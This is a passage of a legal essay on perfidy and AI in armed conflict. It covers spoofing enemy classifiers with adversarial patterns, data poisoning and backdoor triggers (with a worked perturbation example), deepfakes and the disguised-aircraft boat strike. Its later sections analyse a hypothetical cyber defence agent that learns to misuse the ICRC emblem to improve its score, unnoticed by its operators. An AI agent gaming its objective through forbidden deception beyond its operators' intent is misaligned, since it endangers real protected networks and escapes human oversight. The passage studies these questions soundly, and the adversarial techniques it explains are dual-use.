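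This wording is a serious obstacle to convicting a programmer who fooled only software, especially since Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to read definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour. It matters less for states' obligations. The Elements define a crime for one court, and Article 37 is already wider than that crime because it covers capture. The Elements also do not specify how a deception must reach a person.

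Price gives four reasons states should not extend the perfidy rule to machines. One is that the extension is unnecessary for computers, because IHL already protects objects that are not military targets. The same rules protect a hospital's network and its patients, for example. Another is that existing rules cover lies that reach people through computers, such as an emailed offer of surrender that leads to an ambush.

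Price also thinks a wider rule would be unworkable. The pacemaker's software accepts the malware because the malware meets certain programmed conditions, not because the software has concluded anything about legal protection. If the legal test were what software believed, designers might make their programs write log entries such as "Update accepted due to civilian, non-combatant status" without changing how the programs worked. Malware also avoids detection by resembling the code around it, and nearly all of that code is civilian. Soldiers can hide among trees instead of among civilians, but malware has almost no such alternative. He expects that states would ignore a rule that banned this camouflage.

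Price's last reason is that a wider rule would protect armies' trust in their own equipment, which serves neither purpose of the perfidy ban. He takes those purposes to be keeping a way back to peace and protecting people whom the law shields from attack. He draws a comparison with the rules on passwords and uniforms. An army may use the enemy's passwords because everyone expects armies to guard their own, but it generally may not fight in the enemy's uniform, because a uniform cannot do its job if its owner hides it or keeps changing it.

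These arguments fit the pacemaker better than the convoy, because software that installs an update is not sparing anyone. The defenders on the highway had a system with a category for medical vehicles and an instruction not to fire on them, so an investigator could find out which signal stopped it without having to determine what it believed. The comparison with passwords also supports the opposite conclusion for the convoy, because a medical transponder code is more like a flag. It has to be public and stable, or real ambulances could not use it.

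Price's point about commanders can also support either side. If the decision to spare the convoy legally belongs to a commander, the enemy exploited the commander's restraint. The commander trusted medical codes in general when he approved the instruction, even though he knew nothing about this convoy. On that reading, a person did extend confidence, and the word "persons" in the Elements is less of an obstacle to finding perfidy. The difficulty is that his trust came before the lie, and the deceiver took advantage of it without telling him anything.

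William Boothby, one of the main contributors to the *Tallinn Manual*, raises the same problem on an ordinary battlefield. He imagines an AI weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag. An enemy shows the flag and uses the pause to attack personnel. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, Velenczei (2025) accepts that the enemy has invited confidence but doubts that the weapon can form the belief that perfidy requires.

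She argued that lawyers generally understand belief, confidence and trust as conscious mental states. She cited work by Vestrucci, Lumbreras and Oviedo, who find that AI systems can do something close to some aspects of believing, such as drawing conclusions from a recurring pattern, but cannot yet form beliefs. She also cited Troath, who regards talk of trust in military AI as largely a political construct that legitimises its use. She thought perfidy would be easier to establish if a human operator controlled the weapon remotely, since the operator would be the one deceived. For a fully autonomous system, she considered perfidy "highly limited, if not impossible" under current understandings. She also mentioned an emerging debate about whether the law should treat a machine's decisions as a kind of belief.

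### Reliance without belief

Ten months later, Velenczei, writing with White and Kwik, argued for something close to that idea. They propose that lawyers define reliance by function, so that a machine relies on a signal of protected status if the signal leads it to act as the law requires towards protected people, whether or not the machine believes anything. An AI system that classifies a truck as medical, and therefore holds back an otherwise lawful attack, meets this test.

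Their definition of AI-on-AI perfidy has four parts. The deceiver simulates a cue of protected status, such as a digital identifier or an electromagnetic signature. He designs the deception to exploit how the enemy's AI system recognises things, whether or not it would also fool a person. The deception makes the system comply with the law, for example by holding fire or sending forces elsewhere. The deceiver then exploits that compliance to harm people.

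The definition covers only people who deliberately design, deploy or direct a system in bad faith. It does not address tactics that a system invents itself, and it leaves out the destruction of equipment. If the convoy had destroyed only uncrewed launchers, its owners would not have committed prohibited perfidy under this definition or Article 37. The exclusion of equipment will matter more as armies put fewer people near the front.

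White and his co-authors base their reading on the ban's protective purpose, citing the British military manual and the ICRC's commentary. A false medical signal damages the protection of real medical convoys in much the same way whether a soldier or a classifier reads it. But purpose is a limited guide to a treaty, because interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, and "lead him to believe" is not a natural way to describe fooling a classifier.

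They also argue that a narrow reading would create a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army builds its systems to respect protected people, the easier those systems become to exploit. If the law allowed this exploitation, armies would have a reason to make their systems ignore protective signals, and the people who depend on those signals would suffer.

The paradox is a version of the problem with false surrenders, but machines could make it worse. Human deceivers have to find people willing to take part in each trick, while the owner of a spoofing technique that works against one enemy system can copy it across a fleet of vehicles. Soldiers who hear about an ambush react in different ways, but a deceived army could respond by changing the settings on all its systems with one update, and every real ambulance in the area might lose its protection on the same day.

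Boothby counters in part that AI systems might be harder to deceive because they feel no fear, stress or empathy. White, Kwik and Velenczei see some merit in this but think a system that applies a rule consistently is vulnerable because it is predictable. An enemy can probe it until he knows exactly what makes it hold fire.

Price had already described much of the paradox in 2020. He imagined soldiers wearing stickers that look meaningless to people but that an autonomous weapon reads as a red cross. He accepted that armies might respond by giving up systems that distinguish civilians from fighters better than people can, or by relaxing the standards programmed into them. The two sides agree about much of the danger but not about the remedy. Price would leave the rule on perfidy unchanged and extend the rule on emblems to images intended to look like an emblem to a machine.

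That proposal would fill part of the gap without stretching the meaning of "believe", but it would not help civilians, who have no emblem. If armed men wore a fabric pattern that made an enemy weapon classify them as civilians, a wider emblem rule would not apply, but the functional reading would, provided that they intended that result and used it to kill or wound someone.

The paradox is a prediction about incentives. White and his co-authors give no example of an army that has weakened its systems' recognition of protective signals for this reason. An army that did so could violate its duty to distinguish civilians and medical units from military targets, whatever the enemy had done. The perfidy ban puts the blame on the deceiver and gives armies less excuse to respond in that way.

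Like Velenczei, Kwik has moved away from the human reading. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), he preferred the view that Article 37 refers to a human adversary and that machines cannot be fooled, because they only execute their programming. He thought perfidy easier to argue if an adversarial pattern led a human operator to cancel a strike. In 2026 he and his two co-authors, including Velenczei, make the functional argument and cite the 2024 paper without explaining the change.

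For the obligations of states, the functional reading seems better in cases like the convoy, where the defenders' system carries out a legal duty to hold fire. This reading is narrower than the view of the *Tallinn Manual* majority, since installing a false update does not clearly spare anyone, so it may not cover the pacemaker case. For criminal trials, the text gives stronger support to the human reading. The same false convoy could therefore put a state in breach of Article 37 while its programmers escaped conviction for treacherous killing.

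### How a pattern fools a classifier

Kwik describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed an object that anyone would recognise as a turtle, but that they had designed to make Google's image classifier label it a rifle. The classifier did so with about 90 per cent confidence, and kept doing so when they rotated it.

Developers train a classifier of this kind on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until it usually produces the right label. They do not give it a definition of a tank, and it may rely on features that people cannot see or would consider irrelevant. An odd sticker may therefore cause a serious error in a classifier that a snowstorm does not affect.

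Small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, as in this simplified example. Suppose a classifier takes an image made up of 100,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image "ambulance" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and a photograph of a tank scores −0.5. An attacker who knows the weights raises each number by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. This raises the total by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1. The tank now scores +0.5, and the classifier labels it an ambulance.

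No number has changed by more than a hundredth, so a person would see the same tank. Modern classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many respond to small changes similarly enough for the trick to work. In an experiment that Kwik cites, an average distortion of about 0.0065 made a model misclassify a whole set of images.

An attacker on a battlefield cannot edit the enemy's camera images, so he has to put the deceptive pattern on a uniform, a vehicle or a radio signal, and it has to work at different distances and angles. But he does not need to break into the enemy's system. According to Kwik, the technology company Tencent showed in 2019 that an image on a roadside screen could make Tesla cars switch on their windscreen wipers.

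A more patient enemy can tamper with the training data, which Kwik calls poisoning. He compares it to secretly teaching soldiers during squad training to rush into any room with a red carpet. Their commander will not notice until they enter such a room. An attacker can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor, so the system works normally until a chosen trigger appears. In one experiment, adding a single pixel made a number classifier read every digit as 8.

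It is easier to make an AI system misclassify something than to make it choose a particular wrong label. A soldier who wants to avoid detection needs the system to output anything except "soldier", while an attacker who wants to pass as an ambulance needs it to output "ambulance". Deceivers usually cannot check which label the enemy's system gave them, which makes their intent harder to judge.

### Which tricks cross the line?

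The table sorts five deceptions aimed at a classifier. In every case except the decoy, the deceiver is assumed to go on to kill or wound someone while the enemy's system holds fire.

| Deception | If perfidy requires human trust | If functional reliance is enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern that hides a tank | Ruse | Ruse | The system misses the tank but does not treat it as protected |
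| A decoy that draws fire | Ruse | Ruse | The system detects a military target, not a protected one |
| A copied red cross | Improper use of the emblem, and perfidy if it also deceives a person | Improper use and perfidy | Article 38 bans the misuse itself |
| A false entry in a register of protected vehicles | Perfidy only if it deceives a person | Perfidy | The entry claims protection, but it may not count as a recognised sign |
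| Meaningless noise that a model reads as "ambulance" | Ruse unless it deceives a person | Perfidy if the deceiver intended a protected label | People see no sign, but the system holds fire as it would for a real ambulance |

Hiding a tank from a classifier is a new form of camouflage. Drawing fire with false signals also has accepted equivalents. The *Tallinn Manual* lists dummy computer systems and honeypots (decoy networks set up to attract hackers) among lawful ruses. A decoy may still endanger civilians, and its maker may then have duties unrelated to perfidy.

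Copying a red cross is unlawful on either view. The *Tallinn Manual* experts applied the same rule to electronic protective markings, such as those in an annex to Additional Protocol I. If the convoy's transponder codes imitated one of those signals, they might violate Article 38 on their own.

A false registry entry is harder to classify. The experts disagreed about a faked ICRC email address, and their reasons also apply here. Some thought the emblem rule covers only the listed signs, so using an "icrc.org" address to get malware past a filter would not break it. Others asked whether people would reasonably rely on the indicator when deciding to give protection, and thought the address met that test. An entry in a register that armies consult before firing would easily meet it too. Simply claiming protected status would not, since the experts agreed that an email from a Hotmail account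 claiming to come from an ICRC delegate does not misuse the emblem. Warring parties can also agree on new indicators, and digital emblems would give them one.

Whether it is perfidy to use noise that a model classifies as an ambulance depends almost entirely on intent. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that designing the noise to obtain protection, and then exploiting that protection, is equivalent to displaying a false emblem. They describe a cyber agent that treats a network user as protected because the user's traffic resembles a humanitarian organisation's, although traffic data is not a protective sign. They would apply the same test to someone who imitated that traffic on purpose.

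Henderson and colleagues draw a similar line for uncrewed vehicles generally, between deliberately inviting confidence in a protected status and only taking advantage of the enemy's failure to notice the vehicle. Shaping an underwater drone like a fish is closer to camouflage, since animals have no special protection under the law of armed conflict. Land vehicles do not need to carry distinguishing marks, though they must not carry false ones. So if an enemy classifier happens to label an unmarked robot truck "civilian", the truck's operator has made no false claim.

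The test is harder to apply when the enemy chooses the labels. Suppose a weapon sorts everything it sees into "military" and "civilian". Any camouflage that works against it will produce the label "civilian". If the output alone decided whether this was perfidy, an army could turn its enemy's camouflage into perfidy through its own software design, much as Price feared with the log entries. Asking what the deceiver intended avoids that result, but it does not resolve the case of a deceiver who has tested his pattern on a captured weapon and knows that the weapon will label his soldiers "civilian". Kwik thinks an intention to abuse IHL is easier to show when someone knowingly produces a protected label, but knowing that a pattern will produce the label is not quite the same as wanting the protection that comes with it.

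Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a system detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof of a military building. The system cancels a strike because it predicts too much civilian harm. He leans towards saying this is not human shielding, since nobody is in danger, but he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either way. If the building's defenders used the pause to attack, the four-part definition from 2026 would seem to cover the deception, because the imaginary civilians are a false cue of protection.

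### When the deceiver becomes the attacker

Most of these tricks cause a false negative, in which the system misses a real target. A deceiver can also cause a false positive, in which the system detects a target that is not there. Kwik imagines an enemy handing out bags with an adversarial pattern at a village market. The pattern causes a defensive gun turret to classify the shoppers as fighters and fire on them. The enemy has caused the shooting, even though the turret belongs to the opposing army.

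IHL places its strictest duties on whoever carries out an attack, which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines in terms of violence. Since the spread of cyber operations, lawyers have increasingly looked at the effects of an act. On this approach, using something that is not itself violent, such as a patterned bag or a line of computer code, can count as an attack if violent consequences were intended or foreseeable.

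Kwik applies this approach to patterns that fool AI systems. If the deceiver wants the enemy's weapon to fire on the enemy's own troops, he is attacking them. If he wants it to fire on civilians, he is attacking civilians, which is unlawful and possibly a war crime. Often he does not care what the weapon hits, as long as it wastes ammunition or its owner loses faith in it and withdraws it. In those cases Kwik asks whether the deceiver could reasonably foresee that people would be hurt or property damaged. The same pattern might therefore be a harmless countermeasure in an open field but an attack in a crowded town.

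A deceiver who counts as an attacker must check that whatever the enemy's system will fire on is a lawful target, compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions, such as triggering the pattern only when few civilians are nearby. Otherwise, he must still take constant care to spare civilians, but he does not have to make the proportionality calculation.

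Causing a weapon to miss its target is usually not an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. Some lawyers would call it an attack if it seriously damaged the enemy's military capacity. Kwik thinks the classification would have little practical effect, since these deceptions add little risk for civilians.

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 expert restatement of the law on newer military technologies, takes a similar approach to hacked weapons. Kwik explains that Rule 45 makes a person who "wrests control" of a weapon system responsible for its use, according to how much control he has and for how long. Under the commentary, a hacker with partial control is responsible if he chooses what the weapon strikes, or intends it to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If he can foresee that his interference will make the weapon indiscriminate but does not intend this, under the manual he may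 violate the duties of constant care and precaution. Kwik infers that the duties of an attacker then stay with the weapon's owner.

Kwik would transfer those duties to the deceiver because many adversarial patterns are invisible to people, so even a careful owner may be unable to detect one before the weapon fires. If neither side had to take the precautions required of an attacker, civilians would bear the risk. Boothby's view is closer to the manual's. He calls an action that only redirects violence away from its intended object a "parry". In his account, people who parry do not become the attacker, because they are not trying to use the weapon as their own.

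An example Kwik mentions shows the difficulty with his proposal. During the Second World War, the British fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Presumably the British wanted to protect military targets, not to have their own people's homes destroyed. If foreseeable harm always made a deception an attack, Britain would have been attacking its own civilians. Kwik limits his proposal to deceptions aimed at AI systems because such deceptions are invisible. But the Germans could not see through the false reports either, so invisibility does not fully explain why deceiving software should carry heavier duties than deceiving an intelligence officer.

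Harm is also harder to foresee when the deception happens long before it. Someone who poisons a weapon's training data may not know where, or even whether, the enemy will use the weapon. Kwik thinks it is unreasonable to expect the deceiver to calculate proportionality for a deployment that is still a month away. A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver decides when to trigger it and can see who is nearby.

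In every one of these cases, the weapon's owner must still monitor the system, protect it against tampering that he could foresee and identify, and step in if it becomes dangerous to civilians. Once the army at the market realises that its turret is firing at people because of their bags, it must stop the turret, no matter who handed out the bags.

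## Who answers when an AI system does the deceiving?

Proving perfidy requires showing what the accused soldier intended, which can be hard even when people made every decision. On 2 September 2025 a U.S. military aircraft killed eleven people in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. Four months later, newspapers reported that the aircraft looked like a civilian plane. Experienced military lawyers then publicly disagreed about whether the attack would count as perfidy.

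Intent is harder still to establish when an AI system produces the deception. The people behind the system may have planned the trick in detail, or they may learn of it only when the enemy complains.

### The disguised aircraft

Savage, Schmitt and colleagues report in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that, according to officials briefed on the strike, the aircraft had no military markings and carried its munitions out of sight inside the fuselage. It flew low enough for the people on the boat to notice it, and the boat turned back towards Venezuela before the first strike. Two men survived, climbed onto an overturned piece of the hull and appeared to wave at the plane. A second strike killed them. The plane's transponder was broadcasting a military tail number, but the men probably had no equipment to receive it.

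The Washington Post's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026) reported that the plane belonged to a fleet of crewed Air Force aircraft in civilian paint. One official told the newspaper that nobody had painted it specially for this operation.

Steven Lepper, a retired major general and former deputy head of the Air Force's legal service, thought the reported facts could amount to a war crime if the law of armed conflict applied. In his view, it would be enough that the disguise kept the people on the boat from realising that they should flee or surrender. Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces, put more weight on how the military used the plane. He would let a civilian-looking aircraft carry weapons for self-defence, for instance during a hostage rescue, but not attack while relying on its appearance to gain the enemy's confidence.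 Huntley did not think the transponder solved the problem, since the boat's crew could not receive its signal.

Salon's *The US used a disguised plane in the first drug boat strike* (2026) quotes a more practical test from Corn, who asked whether there was "a credible alternative reason" for using an unmarked aircraft, other than exploiting its apparent civilian status for a tactical advantage. Documents and witnesses can help answer that question without relying only on inferences about a commander's state of mind. Perhaps the plane was the nearest one with suitable sensors and weapons. The older paint fits that explanation, but it does not show why the planners chose this plane for this attack. The military later switched to recognisable aircraft, including Reaper drones, so it evidently did not need a disguise for such strikes. The planning records might show why it used this plane, but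 the aircraft is classified.

Corn also noted that the United States had treated perfidy as a crime outside wars between states. It charged a Guantánamo detainee over al-Qaeda's 2000 bombing of a U.S. Navy ship, in which the attackers acted friendly as they brought a hidden bomb alongside. The detainee's lawyers replied in *Al Nashiri II AE287* (2014), a motion to the military court, that failing to advertise hostile intent is not perfidy and that state practice supports even the use of military boats disguised as civilian ones. A lawyer for the aircrew of September 2025 could argue much the same. The aircrew's case is somewhat stronger, because the bombers pretended to be friendly while the plane only looked harmless.

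### The case against calling it perfidy

An analysis in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, accepts that a military aircraft can commit perfidy by posing as a civilian one. It argues, however, that the attackers probably did not intend to gain an advantage from the disguise, since U.S. forces could sink such boats at will without one. It also suggests that the ban on perfidy, which does not cover damage to property, may not apply if the target was the boat and its cargo.

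That last point does not fit the reporting well. If The Washington Post is right that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved an operation to kill the passengers as well as sink the boat and destroy the drugs, the deaths were part of the aim.

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general who teaches law at Duke University, went further in Lawfire's *Perfidious planes?*. He argued that paint alone proves nothing, since many military aircraft are versions of civilian models. He added that drug traffickers also fly civilian-looking planes, and a plane the enemy uses for hostile purposes has no protection, so making the targets think the aircraft belonged to traffickers would not be perfidy. He also asked why an aircrew that wanted to pass as civilian would broadcast a military identity, especially when cartels were reportedly buying scanners to detect government drones.

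His strongest point comes from the New York Times' own earlier coverage. In September 2025 the newspaper cited a source who said the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft stalking them. If they recognised it as military and turned round for that reason, the disguise had failed before anyone fired, and it is difficult to say that the deception killed them. But the source was anonymous, and the survivors' waving leaves some doubt. They might have taken the aircraft for a passing civilian plane, or they might equally have recognised it as military and waved to ask for rescue or to surrender.

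Dunlap's argument that the military had no need to deceive anyone is weaker. People sometimes use tricks they do not need, and perfidy depends on what the planners intended. His other evidence makes an intent to betray doubtful but does not rule it out.

Under a separate rule, only military aircraft may carry out attacks in armed conflict. Most manuals define a military aircraft as one that carries military markings, according to Just Security, so an unmarked plane that attacks would break this rule whatever its crew intended. However, experts who prepared a manual on air and missile warfare concluded that the rule does not bar the use of civilian aircraft in civil wars and other conflicts with armed groups, which is the kind of conflict the Trump administration claimed to be in.

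### No armed conflict, no perfidy

The perfidy ban applies only in armed conflict. Fighting between a state and a non-state group counts as armed conflict only if the group is an organised armed group and the violence reaches a certain intensity. The administration says the United States is at war with drug cartels, and The New Republic's *Trump and Hegseth Face New War Crime Allegation Over Drug Boat Strikes* reported that it called the attack "fully consistent with the law of armed conflict". Most specialists who have commented reject the claim that there was a war.

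Corn is one of them. *Attacking Drug Boats* (Corn and Watkin, 2025) calls the administration's legal case inherently defective, so Corn's test for perfidy assumes a war that he does not believe existed. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) calls the attacks extrajudicial executions under human rights law, and adds that a disguised plane would expose a further failure even under the government's own theory. In September 2026 Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, reached a similar conclusion about 68 strikes, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*.

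Dunlap objects that newspapers cannot both deny there was a war and accuse the military of perfidy. But critics can argue that the killings were unlawful because there was no war, and that the disguise may have been unlawful even if there was one. If there was no war, the plane's appearance matters much less, because peacetime law does not prescribe how states must mark their military aircraft, and killing the people on the boat violated their right to life whatever the plane looked like.

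No official inquiry seems likely to settle what the planners intended. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of the strikes, but it covers only whether the military followed its own targeting procedure. The Associated Press's *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026) reported that the review would not examine whether the strikes were legal.

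### AI as a tool

A deepfake is a video, image or recording that AI has generated or altered to show something that did not happen. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. He appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The head did not fit the body properly and the voice sounded wrong. Zelensky posted a denial the same day.

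If the Russian side was behind the video, it was most likely a ruse. The video gave a false account of what the president had decided. A Ukrainian soldier who believed it would have surrendered expecting the Russians to take him prisoner instead of shooting him. IHL does give him that protection, so he would have been mistaken only about his orders. If the Russians then took him prisoner and treated him properly, they would have captured him by misinformation, just as if they had forged a written order.

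The same video would have been perfidy if its makers had planned to shoot the soldiers who came out, because they would have invited the soldiers to trust a protection they meant to deny them. Shooting the soldiers would also violate Article 41, with or without the deepfake.

Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, gives clearer examples of old forms of perfidy carried out with deepfakes. A deepfake might show a unit surrendering so that the enemy stops firing and the unit can attack. It might also simulate a civilian distress call or a medical evacuation for the same purpose.

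Akkuş also thinks that a deepfake of a commander giving false orders could be perfidy if it leads troops into a trap. That is hard to reconcile with Article 37, for the same reason that imitating an enemy commander's voice is a ruse. In another of his examples, one side broadcasts that a farming village has few men left, and the enemy sends 500 soldiers to capture the village, where troops in camouflage uniforms are waiting. Akkuş first suggests that this is perfidy on a literal reading, but concludes that it is probably a ruse because the attackers could hardly show that they had entered the village trusting in IHL.

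Other rules limit deepfakes even when the perfidy ban does not. A video that puts a red cross on an ammunition truck would misuse the emblem. Akkuş warns that altering a satellite image so that a civilian district looks like a military base could lead to an unlawful attack. Under Kwik's approach to adversarial patterns, whoever altered the image might then also count as an attacker. Like the perfidy ban, these rules apply only once there is an armed conflict.

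Existing accounts of responsibility cover these cases. A person chose the message, used software to make it look real and published it, so a court can look for intent in what that person did. The difficult part is identifying the person, and nobody has publicly proved who made the Zelensky video.

### A system built to fake protection

It is harder to establish who intended what when engineers build the deception into a machine and other people send it into battle. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe one such case, a false medical convoy, in the Lieber Institute article. Perfidy requires what Velenczei calls "a mental state capable of consciousness and intentionality", which the vehicles lack, so the intent has to come from the people who build or deploy them.

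Corn's question about the plane also applies to the convoy. Investigators could ask whether there was a credible reason for the trucks to transmit medical codes other than to stop the enemy from firing. If the trucks sometimes carry wounded soldiers, someone may have forgotten to change the setting. If they have only ever carried munitions, it is hard to think of an innocent reason.

The answer is less obvious if the signal came from a learning process. Engineers might instruct a program to search for radio signals that reduce enemy fire, and the program might find noise that the enemy's classifier labels "ambulance". White and his co-authors expect that the state could then claim that the deception was an unforeseen by-product of learning. To test that claim, investigators would need access to the system, the skill to analyse it and some knowledge of how its designers made their choices,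 which an enemy would not get by capturing a truck and its software.

The most useful evidence would be what the designers saw before they released the system. Suppose an officer approved the trucks after reading a test report that the enemy's classifier labelled them as medical vehicles. He could no longer say he had not foreseen the effect. He might still say he approved them for another reason, such as better armour, but he would have to explain why he left the signal on.

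Large organisations also divide up knowledge. A programmer might write software that imitates medical signals to test his own army's sentries. A technician later installs it on trucks because it seems to reduce losses. The commander who orders the attack knows only that these trucks tend to get through. Together they have done everything the definition of perfidy describes, but perhaps none of them intended to abuse legal protection. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that causing an unlawful attack with an autonomous weapon is not enough for criminal liability, which also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Additional Protocol I does not explain how to combine one person's knowledge with another's order.

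### A tactic nobody ordered

White, Kwik and Velenczei deliberately left out deceptions that a system discovers for itself. Kwik had examined these six months earlier in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Articles of War, 2025), written with Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company. Their example is a cyber defence agent, an AI system that detects attacks on a military network and decides how to respond. Armies want such agents because they have too few human specialists and because cyberattacks can move faster than people. Lawyers have paid little attention to these agents, since protecting one's own network seems harmless.

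Kwik and Wiese assume that developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that score well. The developers give the agent a goal, such as keeping the number of successful attacks as low as possible, but don't specify how to achieve it. The agent may learn from past data that attackers hit systems linked to the ICRC less often. It may also process some of the many web pages explaining that the ICRC has protected status.

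Cyber defence agents can already set up decoys, including fake systems that resemble someone else's. If an agent disguises a military network as an ICRC system, a law-abiding enemy will leave the network alone, and the agent's score will improve.

A made-up example shows how the scoring leads there. Suppose a network faces 100 attempted intrusions a day, one in ten succeeds, and the agent loses one point for each success. The agent can use only one tactic at a time.

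| Tactic | Attempts that continue | Successful intrusions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 100 | 10 | −10 |
| Ordinary decoys that divert half the attackers | 50 | 5 | −5 |
| Posing as the ICRC, when 80 attackers in 100 respect the emblem | 20 | 2 | −2 |
| Posing as the ICRC, when 40 attackers in 100 respect the emblem | 60 | 6 | −6 |

The agent will end up posing as the ICRC against an enemy who usually respects the emblem, while ordinary decoys work better against one who often ignores it. The compliance paradox thus appears here too, since the trick works best against law-abiding opponents. The score also leaves out the harm to a real ICRC server when someone later attacks it because they no longer trust the emblem.

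Kwik and Wiese base this on reasoning, not an experiment. Each step is plausible, and AI models have deceived people in tests without being told to, but nobody has shown a cyber defence agent making this discovery. *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), a summary from the Asser Institute, where Kwik works, adds that the agent could misuse the emblem before a human operator noticed.

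### Why the emblem rule applies and the perfidy ban may not

Kwik and Wiese conclude that the operators' side would break Article 38 even if no operator intended or foresaw the disguise. They cite a commentary by Bothe and others, but the passage shows only that misuse can break the article without deceiving anyone, not that it can do so without anyone intending it.

Article 38 of Additional Protocol I includes the word "deliberately" in its ban on misusing other recognised signs, such as the emblem for cultural property, but not in its ban on misusing the red cross. This suggests that the red cross rule does not depend on intent, and that a state might not be in breach if its agent imitated a protected museum's emblem without anyone's knowledge.

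Article 38 bans the misuse itself, so it applies whether the disguise fools a person or an enemy AI system. It is harder to say what counts as using the emblem. A fake website with a red cross on it clearly does, but the disagreement over fake ICRC email addresses extends to internet addresses and the data that accompanies network traffic.

The perfidy ban probably does not apply, because a purely defensive agent kills, injures and captures nobody, and nobody intended to betray the enemy's confidence. The agent might cause physical harm if its developers also allowed it to strike back at attackers. Even if people died, there would still be no intent to betray the enemy's confidence.

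Under the Rome Statute, misuse of the emblem is a crime only if it results in death or serious injury, so the Asser Institute's summary goes too far when it refers to an "accidental" war crime. The state may have broken the law here without anyone committing a crime.

Kwik and Wiese think it is probably lawful for the agent to make the military network look civilian as long as it only defends, because feigning civilian status is forbidden mainly as a means of killing, injuring or capturing. They compare the disguise to camouflage. But attackers who discover the trick may become less careful with real civilian networks, so the practical harm resembles that of a false emblem even though the law treats the two differently.

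Lawyers disagree about whether an agent may imitate the enemy's network. On a narrow view, using the enemy's insignia is unlawful only in support of an attack, so a defensive agent may do it. On a broader view, which follows the wording of Article 39, disguising a military network as the enemy's would be unlawful because it shields military operations.

### Can the law close the gap?

Suppose the agent starts posing as the ICRC on a Monday. On Thursday an analyst reads its logs and tells the commander, who leaves the agent running because intrusions have fallen. From Thursday the commander is responsible for deliberate misuse. If he then uses the disguised server to launch an operation that kills someone, while the enemy spares the server because of the emblem, he has the intent that perfidy requires. If he stops the agent on Thursday, the state has still broken Article 38 for three days,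 but nobody has committed perfidy.

The gap in responsibility is therefore the time before anyone knows about the disguise. One way to fill it is to ask whether the operators could have foreseen the disguise. Kwik uses foreseeable harm to decide when the maker of an adversarial pattern has the duties of an attacker. Developers will find it harder to call the disguise unforeseeable now that Kwik and Wiese have described it. But foreseeing that something might happen is very different from intending to exploit it, and White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open what standard should apply to systems that can discover such tactics.

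Recklessness is closer to intent. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, like a commander who reads a warning about an AI agent and deploys it without checking. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and judges at the International Criminal Court have generally not accepted recklessness instead. Article 37 also requires intent to betray. Extending perfidy to reckless deployment would require changing the rule, and it might give commanders a reason not to read warnings.

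Weapons reviews could catch the problem earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It is unclear whether this duty covers software that is not a weapon. Akkuş treats deepfake technology as a means or method of warfare, but the case is weaker for an agent that only guards a network. Buchan (2026) argues that a review should also help commanders understand how they can use AI lawfully. That would be useful here because the danger depends on the goal and the freedom that operators give the agent.

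Even when a review takes place, an agent that keeps learning afterwards may acquire tactics the reviewers never saw. Reviewing a weapon also does not settle whether a particular attack with it is lawful. In the case of the disguised aircraft, the Pentagon told the New York Times that each of its aircraft goes through a process to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. That may be true, and on Huntley's account a civilian-looking plane can be lawful to own, but the dispute was about one attack with it.

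Command responsibility makes a commander liable for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A prosecutor could not use the "should have known" standard for an AI system's deception, because the doctrine assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a program cannot commit a crime or be punished for one. The prosecutor would instead have to accuse the commander of his own wrongdoing in deploying the system, and prove intent or knowledge.

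*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, have affirmed human responsibility and a responsible chain of human command and control. It also notes that an autonomous military system may operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. The principle of human responsibility rules out blaming the machine, but it leaves open which person is responsible and what that person must have known.

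State responsibility fills more of the gap than any other doctrine. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, and it need not have intended the breach unless the obligation itself requires intent. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a warring party is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and those members deploy and run the agent. If the agent misuses the red cross emblem, the state could therefore have to stop the misuse and make up for the damage, even though no one goes to prison. The same reasoning does not work for perfidy, because intent is part of that obligation and a state can have intent only through people.

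The victim would also have to prove which state ran the network. If the agent's owner denies everything, the victim may have only a fake website as evidence and have to guess who was responsible.

### Remedies and their limits

Kwik and Wiese want developers to combine reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which uses examples that people have chosen and labelled. People could then teach the agent which domains, signs and internet addresses it must not imitate, and leave it free to look for other defences. In the scoring example above, a four-point penalty for posing as the ICRC would lower that tactic's score from −2 to −6, making ordinary decoys, at −5, the better choice.

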